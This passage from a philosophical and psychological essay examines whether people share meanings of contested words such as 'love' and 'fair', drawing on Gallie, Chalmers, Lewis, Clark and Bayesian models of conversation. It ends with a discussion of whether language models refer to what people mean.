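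Bagley's proposal explains why each theory is convincing about only some cases. Kolodny's theory describes a mother at a recital well but Alcibiades badly, because it describes attachment. Bagley's proposal also removes some disagreements, since a philosopher who means aesthetic love needn't contradict one who means attachment.

A couple may have to decide which kinds of love they owe each other. If a wife tells her husband that she feels strong esteem and lively friendship for him, he can accept that this is a kind of love and still be devastated, because he wanted a different kind. He may well say that the kind he wanted is the real one.

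### Gallie's bowling teams

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) examined disputes that continue even after someone points out that people use a word in different ways. Each side maintains that its own use is the proper one and supports this with respectable arguments. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

Gallie imagined a game like skittles, with no points, judges or final. One team specialises in fast bowling, and others in direction, height, swerve or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters say that theirs does. At any moment, one team has the largest and loudest crowd, but the other supporters don't take this as proof that it plays best. The teams compete both for the title and for acceptance of their own view of what deserves it.

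From this example Gallie drew seven conditions for what he called an essentially contested concept. "Love" meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Does "love" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | Partly: "real love" is praise, but people also fall in love without achieving anything |
| The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole | Yes |
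| People can rank its parts in different orders of importance | Yes: some put desire first and others care |
| What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Probably: illness or long separation may call for new ways of loving |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria | Often in arguments, rarely at the end of a phone call |
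| Everyone's use derives from an original exemplar whose authority they all accept | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Hard to tell |

The fifth condition is harder to meet than it seems. Marti and colleagues' participants misjudged how many others shared their ideas of animals and politicians. If people make the same mistake about love, they may contest each other's uses of the word without knowing it until a quarrel reveals the difference.

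Gallie admitted that none of his examples fits his conditions perfectly, so love's imperfect fit doesn't rule it out as an essentially contested concept. Phrases narrower than "love" may fit better. Gallie mentions "a good husband", and imagines someone conceding that a man was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his voice, then adding a "but". "A loving marriage" is similar, since it clearly names an achievement and couples defend their own versions of it against other people's.

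### Are they playing the same game?

Gallie raised a strong objection to his own account. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they may have different aims, and only confusion and a shared word would make them seem to be competing. Similarly, a woman who thinks love is passion and a man who thinks it is loyalty may be discussing different things. They would then have no more reason to quarrel than two people who use "bank", one to mean a riverbank and the other a place that keeps money.

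Gallie argued that teams are contesting the same championship if they all learned the game by imitating and adapting the play of the same earlier team, or tradition of teams. They all accept that this exemplar showed how to play, but one team's admirers noticed the exemplar's speed and another's noticed its direction. Each team can then cite facts to support its claim to be the true successor, and they have no general principle for deciding between their claims.

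Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to professionalism in medicine. Both camps in the debate over professionalism claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. They give different weight to its parts, such as autonomy and accountability, and Bowker argues that neither camp has its facts wrong.

People don't all learn what love is from the same exemplar. One person may have learned it from her grandparents' marriage, another from films and a third from sermons about God's love. Gallie allowed that art has several traditions instead of one exemplar, and said that in an intelligent discussion it is usually clear which tradition people have in mind. His point applies better to two Christians debating charity than to a couple whose families showed love in quite different ways.

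The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a less demanding test of whether people are talking about the same thing. Writing about fairness in 1972, he described a group whose members agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test controversial cases against them. They share a concept, although they have different theories, or conceptions, of what makes the standard cases unfair. The two friends agreed about every marriage they discussed before the neighbour's, so they have standard cases in common and are probably arguing about the same thing. Two people who disagreed about most marriages would have much less reason to think they were talking about the same thing.

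Gallie also thought that such arguments can be worthwhile even though nobody can win them. Suppose someone half believes that passion is the most important part of love, and then watches the neighbour visit her husband every day. They may see more clearly something they had always valued in the marriages they admired, and change their mind. Someone who believes in passion more firmly may admire the same visits without changing their mind. Gallie thought the first person's change of mind could be reasonable, given what they already valued, even if the evidence would not convince everyone.

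### Banning the word

Some arguments that look like Gallie's contests really are confusions, and *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to find them. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

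Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means, even if they use the word in the same sense. For example, if both rely on the community's meaning of "go round" but one is mistaken about what that meaning is, their argument about the squirrel is verbal. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another.

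His test is to ban the word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about. This new disagreement has to be part of the old one. Roughly, if reasonable people came to agree that the new sentence is true, they should also agree that the original is true, and if they came to agree that the new one is false, they should also agree that the original is false. If the parties find such a sentence, and their disagreement over it isn't itself verbal, the original dispute was about more than the word. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal.

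Suppose Joan says Peter doesn't really love her, and Peter says he does. They agree to continue without "love", "adore" and similar words. Joan says, "If I had to move away for treatment, you wouldn't leave your job." Peter says he would leave it tomorrow. They disagree about what he would do, and their original argument was partly about this, not just about the word "love". If Joan came to believe him, she would accept that he loves her, and if Peter realised that he would stay behind, he would have to stop claiming that he does.

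Or they may agree that he would go. They may also agree that he would nurse her for years and put her health before his career, but that he never misses her when she is away and prefers to spend his evenings alone. They can then use what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit and split the word in two. Love-1 is a readiness to put her good before his own, for her sake, and love-2 is love-1 together with delight in her company. Joan and Peter agree that he has love-1 and lacks love-2. If this settles the matter for both of them, their dispute was verbal.

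Most couples would keep arguing after separating the two senses. Joan is likely to say that love-2 is what matters in a marriage, and Peter that love-1 is worth more because it lasts. This disagreement is real, and clearer than the one they started with. Chalmers expects the same result in some philosophical debates. People who have split "freedom" into two senses, for example, may still disagree about which kind people truly value.

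It is less clear whether this disagreement was part of the original one. Chalmers considers people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit but argue about whether it is a planet. They might also disagree about whether astronomers should use whatever terms are most useful to science. Settling that question could end their argument, but only by settling how to use the word "planet", so he doesn't count the disagreement about terms as part of the dispute about Pluto. Similarly, if Joan persuaded Peter that marriage calls for love-2, he might stop saying that he "really" loves her without changing his mind about anything he feels or would do.

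The test also has an exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned that word could no longer state a moral disagreement, even if they had one. Chalmers thinks that in English this happens only with words for especially basic concepts. Joan might claim that love is one of these, and that what she misses in Peter is not delight or care or anything else she could name. The test can't show that she is wrong, but it also doesn't help Peter much to understand what she means.

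### Arguing about how to use a word

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) says that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. But people often carry on, and they may have good reason to. In a 2013 paper, the philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued that many such disputes are about how people ought to use a word, which they called metalinguistic negotiation.

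Plunkett and Sundell discuss an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew how fast he ran and that he was a horse. One side used "athlete" to include horses and the other didn't, so each may have said something true in its own sense of the word. Plunkett and Sundell hold that the two sides still disagreed, because each was arguing for its own use of the word, and how the word is used determines who gets a certain kind of honour.

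On this view, Joan and Peter can disagree even though they mean different things by "love" and know all the same facts about Peter. Joan is resisting a use of the word that would leave her no grounds for complaint. If Peter "really loves" her, people will expect her to be patient with him, and perhaps grateful, but if he doesn't, her wish to leave looks more reasonable. Replacing "love" with two terms, love-1 and love-2, doesn't remove this conflict, because both want the ordinary word and the expectations that come with it.

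Chalmers would accept much of this. He says words matter in law, contracts and promises, and that it can make a serious practical difference which acts a community counts as "torture" or "terrorism". A couple who promised to love each other must decide what counts as love before they can decide whether they kept the promise.

Joan might protest that she is talking about her marriage and has no interest in how English speakers use a word. Her objection is fair if Plunkett and Sundell are describing what she has in mind. They can reply that people often negotiate over a word by using it. Someone who says "That's not a meal, that's a snack" is setting a standard for what counts as a meal without talking about the word "meal". Still, getting Peter to use the word her way wouldn't give Joan what she wants, which is for him to look forward to her coming home.

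### Replacing the concept

If people can argue about how to use a word, they can also decide to use it differently. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended this for scientific purposes. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. He thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, as far as the other aims allow, simple.

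He called a concept "fruitful" if it helped people state general truths. One of his examples was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because the animals in the narrower group have much more in common. In a passage from *Moby-Dick* that Chalmers quotes, Ishmael still insists that the whale is a fish, while listing its lungs and warm blood. He could agree with the zoologists about every fact of whale anatomy. They haven't proved him wrong about the old word and can only offer him a more useful one.

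The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with an exact one, changes the subject. He argued that the exact concept doesn't resolve a person's puzzlement about the everyday one. He compared explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Sternberg's category of "empty love" helps psychologists compare thousands of relationships, but it gives the dutiful husband's wife no reason to replace her own sense of "love" with Sternberg's.

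Philosophers who favour conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, can reply that changing the subject is sometimes a good idea, because a new concept can fairly replace an old one if it serves the same purpose. This seems right for "fish", at least among zoologists, who agree on what the word is for. People who disagree about love often disagree about what the word is for as well. One person wants it to mark a feeling worth waiting for, and another wants it to mark a commitment that outlasts feelings, so a definition that improves the word for one makes it worse for the other.

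### Three exact definitions of fairness

Even an exact definition may not end a disagreement over a concept such as fairness. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined a computer-generated score that courts in a Florida county used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that sold the score replied that people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Each side was appealing to a reasonable idea of fairness.

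Three measures make the conflict precise. Suppose a test flags some people as likely to reoffend. The true positive rate is the share of actual reoffenders it flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It seems fair for each measure to be the same in two groups.

The three are connected through the base rate, p, which is the share of a group who reoffend. Multiplying p by the true positive rate gives the share of the group that the test flags correctly. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

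false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation in 2017 to show why both sides in the Florida dispute could have their figures right. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and the PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
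| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the test flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

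If the court insists on a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups, then either the PPV or the share of reoffenders flagged must differ between them. If the PPV stays at 0.8, the test can flag only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders, compared with 160 of group B's 200. If the test still flags 80% of reoffenders in both groups, the PPV in group A rises to about 0.94, so a flag is stronger evidence against someone in A than against someone in B. As long as the base rates differ and the test makes some mistakes while finding some reoffenders, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups.

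Chalmers's test shows that this dispute is not only about the word "fair". The parties can ban the word, or split it into fair-1, fair-2 and fair-3, and agree on every number in the table. They will still disagree about whether it is worse to mislead a judge about what a flag means or to place more of the burden of mistakes on innocent people in one group. They may also question the base rates, because police records show whom the police caught, not everyone who offended.

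Gallie thought that arguments about social justice rest on two ideas: giving people what they merit and making sure that everyone who cooperates can live a decent life. He noticed that parents teach both, encouraging a child to show her worth one day and to help the family another. Arithmetic can't determine which idea should take priority, or which error a court should most want to avoid. Someone writing a rule for a court, a bank or an AI system can state exactly which rates must be equal, but the people who bear the remaining inequality can understand the rule perfectly and still call it unfair.

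## How do speakers come to understand each other anyway?

People who can't agree on a definition of "love" or "fair" still use both words every day, usually without trouble. In *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues consider three explanations. Differences in meaning may rarely affect everyday conversation, people may quickly repair the misunderstandings that result, or people may misunderstand each other more often than they realise. These explanations are compatible, and research on conversation gives some support to each.

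### Conventions without an agreement

Words depend on convention, since a different sound could have meant love just as well. But people can't have created the first conventions of language by agreeing on them, because they would have needed a language to do so. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis showed how people can have a convention without ever agreeing to it.

Suppose two farmers keep sheep in a valley. One lives on a hill, where he can see floods and wolves coming, and the other lives beside the flock. In a flood she should drive the sheep uphill, and when wolves come she should shut them in the barn. He has a red lamp and a blue lamp to warn her with, but they have never discussed what the colours mean. If floods and wolves are equally common, she will do the right thing this often:

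| | She drives the sheep uphill for red and shuts them in for blue | She shuts the sheep in for red and drives them uphill for blue | She does the same for both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lights red for floods and blue for wolves | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| He lights blue for floods and red for wolves | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| He lights the same lamp for both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two combinations save the sheep every time, and neither is better. Lewis called them signalling systems. Once the farmers are using one, neither farmer has a reason to change alone. They can reach one by luck. If he happens to light the red lamp in a flood and she happens to drive the sheep uphill, each can expect the other to do the same next time. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well.

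In *From partners to populations* (2021), Hawkins, Franke and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs playing a similar game with two words and two objects. At first, the speaker chose a word at random and the listener guessed which object it meant. After a correct guess, each concluded that their partner used that word for that object, and probably used the other word for the other object. They then quickly settled into a stable system. After a wrong guess, they drew conflicting conclusions, and their later exchanges determined which system they reached. The simulation gave less weight to older exchanges, which helps keep an early mistake from confusing a pair for long.

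The simulated players learned after each turn whether they had succeeded, and the farmers will soon notice if their sheep drown. A couple can say "I love you" for years without a comparable test of whether they mean the same thing by it.

### I know that you know

Lewis also required people to know these things about one another. The farmer on the hill should know that his neighbour takes red to mean a flood, she should know that he knows it, and so on. In 1981, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall used a story about a cinema to show that these further levels of knowledge can matter.

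In a simplified version of the example, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that a certain comedy is showing that night. A later edition corrects the listing to a different film. Ann sees the correction and asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film that's on tonight. If he hasn't seen the correction, he will think she means the comedy. He may also think so if he has seen the correction but doesn't know that she has. Even if he knows that she has seen it, he may believe that she doesn't know he has. He then has to wonder whether she would use a description she expects him to misunderstand.

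It is always possible to add another step. If Ann had to check them all before speaking, she would never say anything.

Clark and Marshall, building on Lewis, argue that people rely on a single situation as evidence of what they both know, instead of checking each step separately. Suppose Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with a teapot between them, and each can see the other looking at it. This gives both of them grounds for believing that they both know about the teapot, that they both know that they know, and so on indefinitely. Each only has to assume that the other is attentive and reasonable. What two people have already said to each other can give them the same kind of grounds.

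Belonging to the same community can also help speakers understand each other. Two doctors who know each other's profession can take for granted that they both understand "sclerotic aorta", but neither can assume this of a new patient. Speakers choose their words with such differences in mind. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, point out that people speak to particular listeners, who have particular thoughts and beliefs, and don't expect just anyone to understand what they say.

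Two English speakers can similarly take for granted that love normally involves caring about someone, but not that it has to last.

### Checking as you go

Two people who share a situation or a community start with some common ground, meaning what they take each other to know and accept. They have to add to it as they talk, a process psychologists call grounding. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give an example in which Alan, stumbling a little, asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "Have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". In their view, Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it, because Barbara hadn't understood the last part.

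They divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding it. The listener may not have noticed the speaker's words, may have noticed them but not heard them correctly, or may have heard them correctly but not understood what the speaker meant. Barbara's reply helps Alan because it shows him which part he needs to confirm.

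According to Clark and Brennan, speakers look for positive evidence that a listener has understood, not just a lack of complaints. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh-huh" or continued attention. A fitting reply is usually better evidence, because it shows how the listener has interpreted what was said. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where. Groucho can tell from the question that Chico has mistaken an introduction for an appointment.

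The demand for evidence seems to start another regress, since the other person has to understand an "uh-huh" too. Clark and Brennan reply that some kinds of evidence need no separate acceptance. When Barbara finally answers "no", she both shows that she has understood the question and moves the conversation on.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, propose that people aim to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfectly. When a man tells a woman where he lives, she will want to understand him precisely if she has to find his house, but not if they are making small talk at a party.

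When understanding falls short, people repair it. In one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's examples, someone says he is staying until Monday. His listener asks whether he means a week from tomorrow, and he says yes. Speakers generally prefer to correct themselves, which usually takes fewer turns. But they may also say "what's-his-name" or offer a rough description and let the listener help, because this can take less work overall than finding the perfect phrase first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this minimising collaborative effort.

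Suppose a man says "I love you" and his girlfriend answers "I love you too". Her reply is appropriate and shows that she has recognised a declaration of love. It doesn't show whether she also took him to be promising to move to Leeds with her. By the normal standards of conversation, they have still understood each other and can move on to another topic.

### The ice skater

*Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an older view that speakers refer to something alone, in a single step, by planning and uttering a suitable description. An experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs provides some of the best-known evidence against this view. The two students in each of eight pairs sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same twelve tangrams, abstract figures built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get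 the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

In the first round, one director described a figure as looking like a person who's ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. By the fourth round he was calling it "the ice skater". The averages across pairs show a similar change:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
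| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

The pairs worked quickly, taking about 25 minutes for all six rounds, and the error rate was only 2%.

Descriptions could also be short because a director needs fewer words when fewer figures remain to choose from. This mattered in the first round, where directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. By the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words, even though the number of remaining figures shrank just as fast. The pairs now had descriptions that worked however many figures were left. Practice doesn't fully explain the change either, because earlier research had found that people shorten repeated descriptions less when they talk to a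 tape recorder than to a listener.

Most pairs settled on a common way of seeing a figure, but they could do the task without one. One director called a figure "your monk and my machine-gun". He and his partner had never come to see it the same way, but both knew which figure he meant. In the terms used here, they had the same reference but different conceptions, and that was enough to put the cards in order.

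Tangram figures are much easier to agree on than love, even though they are unfamiliar. Both students had copies of the same figures, and after every round they found out which ones they had misplaced. Two people who use "love" for different cases have no equivalent way to check where they differ.

### Agreements on wording

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called agreements like "the ice skater" conceptual pacts, because people who adopt a name also adopt a way of thinking about the thing. In an experiment that Hawkins and colleagues summarise, speakers first had to pick out a shoe from among other kinds of objects, and called it "the shoe". When the other objects were also shoes, they switched to more specific names such as "the pennyloafer". Many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer" when Brennan and Clark brought back the original objects, although "the shoe" would have been enough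 again. Speakers also hedged more in early rounds than in later ones, using phrases such as "sort of", which suggests that they were offering a name and waiting to see whether their partner accepted it.

Agreements about what to call something are specific to the pair who made them. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who took 54 words to identify a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. When the researchers replaced listeners with newcomers after six rounds, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again. They evidently didn't expect a newcomer to know what they had worked out with their old partner.

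Listeners keep track of pacts too. In 2003, Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan found that people took longer to find an object when a partner replaced the agreed name with a new one than when a newcomer, who had made no agreement, used the same new name. Similarly, if a woman's husband always ends phone calls with "love you" and one day says "take care", she may wonder what is wrong, though she wouldn't if a colleague said it.

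### Guessing at another person's dictionary

Hawkins and colleagues developed a mathematical account of how people form such agreements. They assume a listener doesn't know exactly what words mean to a partner. The listener considers several dictionaries the partner might be using, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the partner speaks.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a friend's "love" requires commitment, and a 0.3 chance that intense feeling is enough. The friend then says, "I loved him after a week." Someone who thinks love requires commitment would rarely say this, so the woman gives it a probability of 0.05 on the first meaning. She gives it 0.6 on the second. By Bayes's rule, she multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the remark, then divides by the total, 0.215, so that the results add up to 1:

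| What the friend's "love" requires | Prior | Probability of the remark | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Only intense feeling | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

One remark has made the less likely meaning the more likely one, because the remark was twelve times as probable if the friend meant "love" in that sense. The woman should still be ready to change her mind. Suppose the friend adds, "I was mad about Tom, but I never loved him", and the woman gives this a probability of 0.3 if love requires commitment and 0.05 if intense feeling is enough. The probability that the friend counts intense feeling as enough then falls from 0.84 to 0.46, and the woman would do well to ask what the friend means by "love".

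The account also covers what she should expect of other people. Hawkins and colleagues assume that each person has their own dictionary but that people in the same community tend to have similar ones. Suppose the woman thinks that either 10% or 70% of the people around her use "love" for intense feeling alone. If she gives 10% a probability of two thirds, the probability that any one person uses the word this way is ⅔ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.7 = 0.3, as before. After the friend's first remark, the probability that 70% of people do so rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Her probability for a stranger therefore rises from 0.3 to about 0.5, compared with 0.84 for the friend. If several more friends talk in the same way, she should come to expect it of strangers too.

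To test this part of the account, Hawkins and colleagues divided 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played a tangram game by text chat with the other three members of their group in turn. Speakers shortened their descriptions as they got used to a partner and lengthened them again when they met a new one, which they would have no reason to do if they kept a single dictionary for everyone. But their opening descriptions became shorter with each new partner, and members of a group increasingly used the same words even when they were not playing together. This suggests that they didn't keep a completely separate dictionary for each partner either, since they would then have had to start from the beginning every time.

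Davidson thought that speakers start with a "prior theory" of how others will interpret them, but that they understand each other when their "passing theories", which they adjust as they talk, coincide. He concluded from this that "there is no such thing as a language". Hawkins and colleagues agree that people adapt to each partner, but they argue that convention supplies the expectations people start with, and that people revise these expectations as they meet more partners.

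The account also explains why speakers start with long descriptions. Suppose there are two objects, and the speaker has two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning the intended one to the listener. If the speaker uses one word, it will mislead the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses both, they will both point to the right object about 30% of the time and to the wrong one about 20% of the time. In the remaining half of cases they conflict, and the listener has to guess. The listener chooses correctly 55% of the time either way, but using both words reduces the risk of a confident mistake. Once a few successes have made the speaker surer of one word, the second is no longer worth the effort.

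The woman's calculation relied on a short list of possible meanings. If her friend uses "love" for something that isn't on the list, such as feeling safe with someone, the woman can't discover it by updating. The friend might also mean the same thing by "love" as the woman does and have committed herself within a week. The 0.05 allows for this, but the woman had to choose that number herself, and in ordinary conversation nobody tells her whether she chose well. The players in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, learned after every turn which figure the speaker had meant.

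### A colour for fairness

The Bayesian account implies that people should have more trouble understanding each other when they start with very different expectations. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested this with colours, which are easier to compare than descriptions. They asked 485 people to pick, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with each of 40 words. People mostly chose similar colours for "lemon", but their choices for "fairness" were scattered. In general, associations varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones.

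Another 107 pairs then played a guessing game. One player tried to convey one of four words by sending a single colour, and the other guessed the word. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

| People's colour associations with the words | Correct in round 1 | Correct in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 67% | 91% |
| Widely varying | 54% | 78% |

Over six rounds, the pairs' communication improved by about 24 percentage points on both kinds of word, so the gap between the two kinds did not narrow. The players moved towards each other's associations, but whoever sent colours first changed less, and the other player ended up closer to the first sender's original choices than to their own. If something similar happens with words, the person who first uses "commitment" in a relationship may have more influence over what the couple later mean by it.

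Murthy and colleagues also found that people could tell which associations others were likely to share. The agreement they expected and the actual agreement had a correlation of 0.88. This is compatible with the evidence that people overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word, because the correlation shows only that people expected more agreement where there was more. They could still have expected too much of it everywhere. Picking a colour for "fairness" is also an odd task and may have made people unusually aware that others would choose differently. They might be less cautious when they use the word in an argument about who should do the dishes.

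### Thinking you have been understood

Even a speaker who knows that a word might be misunderstood has to judge whether the listener has understood it. In 2002, the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked people to convey one meaning of ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers then judged whether their listeners had understood. They overestimated how often this happened, presumably because the sentences seemed clearer to someone who already knew the intended meaning.

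In 2022, Becky Lau, Keysar and colleagues found the same error in a more extreme situation. Native Mandarin speakers spoke to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even when they knew their listeners didn't speak the language. The listeners also thought they had understood far more than they had.

Both experiments gave people little chance to check with each other. In a conversation a listener can ask "What do you mean?", but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners have reasons not to. Listeners who question a phrase that the speaker clearly considers good enough may offend the speaker, or look foolish if they should have understood it. Asking also takes effort. So listeners sometimes pretend to understand, hoping they will catch up later or it won't matter. A nod is then misleading evidence of understanding and encourages the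 speaker's overconfidence.

People can also miss a misunderstanding when both are trying hard to communicate. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 online chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system. They looked for "friction", disruptions caused by the two having different beliefs about what was in their common ground. In one chat, a user thought the word "try" was part of the command he was supposed to type. Neither person noticed until seven turns later, when he got an error message about an unknown command called "try".

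Sarkar and colleagues' annotators found friction in 61% of the chats, including 64% of those that made no progress and 53% of those that solved the problem. With only about 60 chats in each of these groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The annotators often disagreed about where friction occurred, and the researchers had deliberately included more long chats, which tend to contain more of it. The study therefore doesn't show how common such misunderstandings are in general, but it does show that they can last for several turns even when the two people have a definite goal and a computer that rejects wrong answers. The language models the researchers tested could detect open signs of friction but had trouble with subtler ones.

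A couple may misunderstand each other about love for a long time without noticing. If he takes "I'll always love you" as a promise to stay and she meant it as a description of how she feels, they may not discover the difference until she wants to leave.

### Letting interviewers explain

People can catch some of these hidden misunderstandings if someone explains the words before they cause trouble. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested this on government survey questions in 1997. Many survey organisations tell interviewers to read each question exactly as written and not to explain it, so that everybody hears the same words. Schober and Conrad compared this standard method with a more conversational one, in which interviewers could explain what the survey meant by a term if a respondent asked or if the interviewer suspected a misunderstanding.

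Respondents answered questions about fictional people, using documents such as receipts, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether a person had bought any household furniture. If the receipt was for a table, nearly everyone answered correctly, whether or not interviewers could explain the survey's definitions. If it was for a floor lamp, respondents had to know that the survey didn't count lamps as furniture. In complicated cases like this one, they answered correctly about 28% of the time in standard interviews and about 87% when interviewers could explain the definitions.

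Letting interviewers explain the questions made the interviews take more than three times as long. The extra time helped very little when people already understood the question, and the interviewers couldn't always know in advance which cases would be hard. A respondent who is sure that a lamp is furniture has no reason to ask, so it helped that interviewers could also explain without being asked.

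The survey's designers had already decided what counted as furniture, which gave the interviewers an advantage that people in conversation often lack. If a woman asks her partner whether love includes staying through a long illness, he can't look up the answer and may never have considered the question. The two of them may have to decide together what they want to commit to when they use the word.

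## Do language models mean what people mean by abstract words?

Many people conclude that a language model can't mean what they mean by "love", because a system that has never loved can only repeat what others say about it. The model's training text contains more about love than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the model has never had a mother, a partner or a dog. It will answer immediately and at length if asked whether love includes staying through a long illness. A person who has never considered that question can at least imagine the hospital visits and how they would feel.

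This argument has two premises: nobody can mean love by "love" without having experienced love or something close to it, and language models have had no such experience. If the first premise is false, the argument fails even if the second is true.

### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and gradually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

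The octopus manages small talk well, because its replies only have to resemble earlier ones. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what her friend thinks. The octopus can reply that it's a great idea, but it doesn't know what a coconut is. It also can't help when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has only ever had the expressions. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, though they allow that one trained on other kinds of data as well, such as images, might learn some of it. Their argument therefore requires a system to have some contact with what words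 are about, but not to experience love.

Bender and Koller's story of the bear is partly a prediction that a system that learned language only from text, like their octopus, couldn't help an islander who asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. That prediction has not held up well, because current models give practical suggestions when asked the same thing. Bender and Koller can reply that useful advice doesn't prove that a system means anything by it. But the octopus seemed so obviously to lack something because it failed to help, and it is harder to say what a system lacks when it does help.

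Many current models train on images as well as text. This probably helps more with "coconut" than with "love", which has no single object to photograph.

### Borrowing a word from the people who use it

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They start from the externalist view, defended by Putnam and Burge, that a person can refer to elms or arthritis by relying on how other people use the words. A model may be trained only on text, but people wrote that text about elms, illnesses and each other. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer to the same things.

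An example from Putnam shows why history matters. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because nothing connects its path with him. But when a model produces the word "Churchill", the word is connected with him through the many people who wrote about him.

History alone can't be enough, however. A parrot that says "I love you" learned the words from an owner who meant them, but few people think the parrot is referring to love. On Kripke's account of names, someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could set a weaker requirement, such as the ability to use the word in new sentences, apply it to unfamiliar cases and adjust how it is used after a correction,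 which models have and parrots don't.

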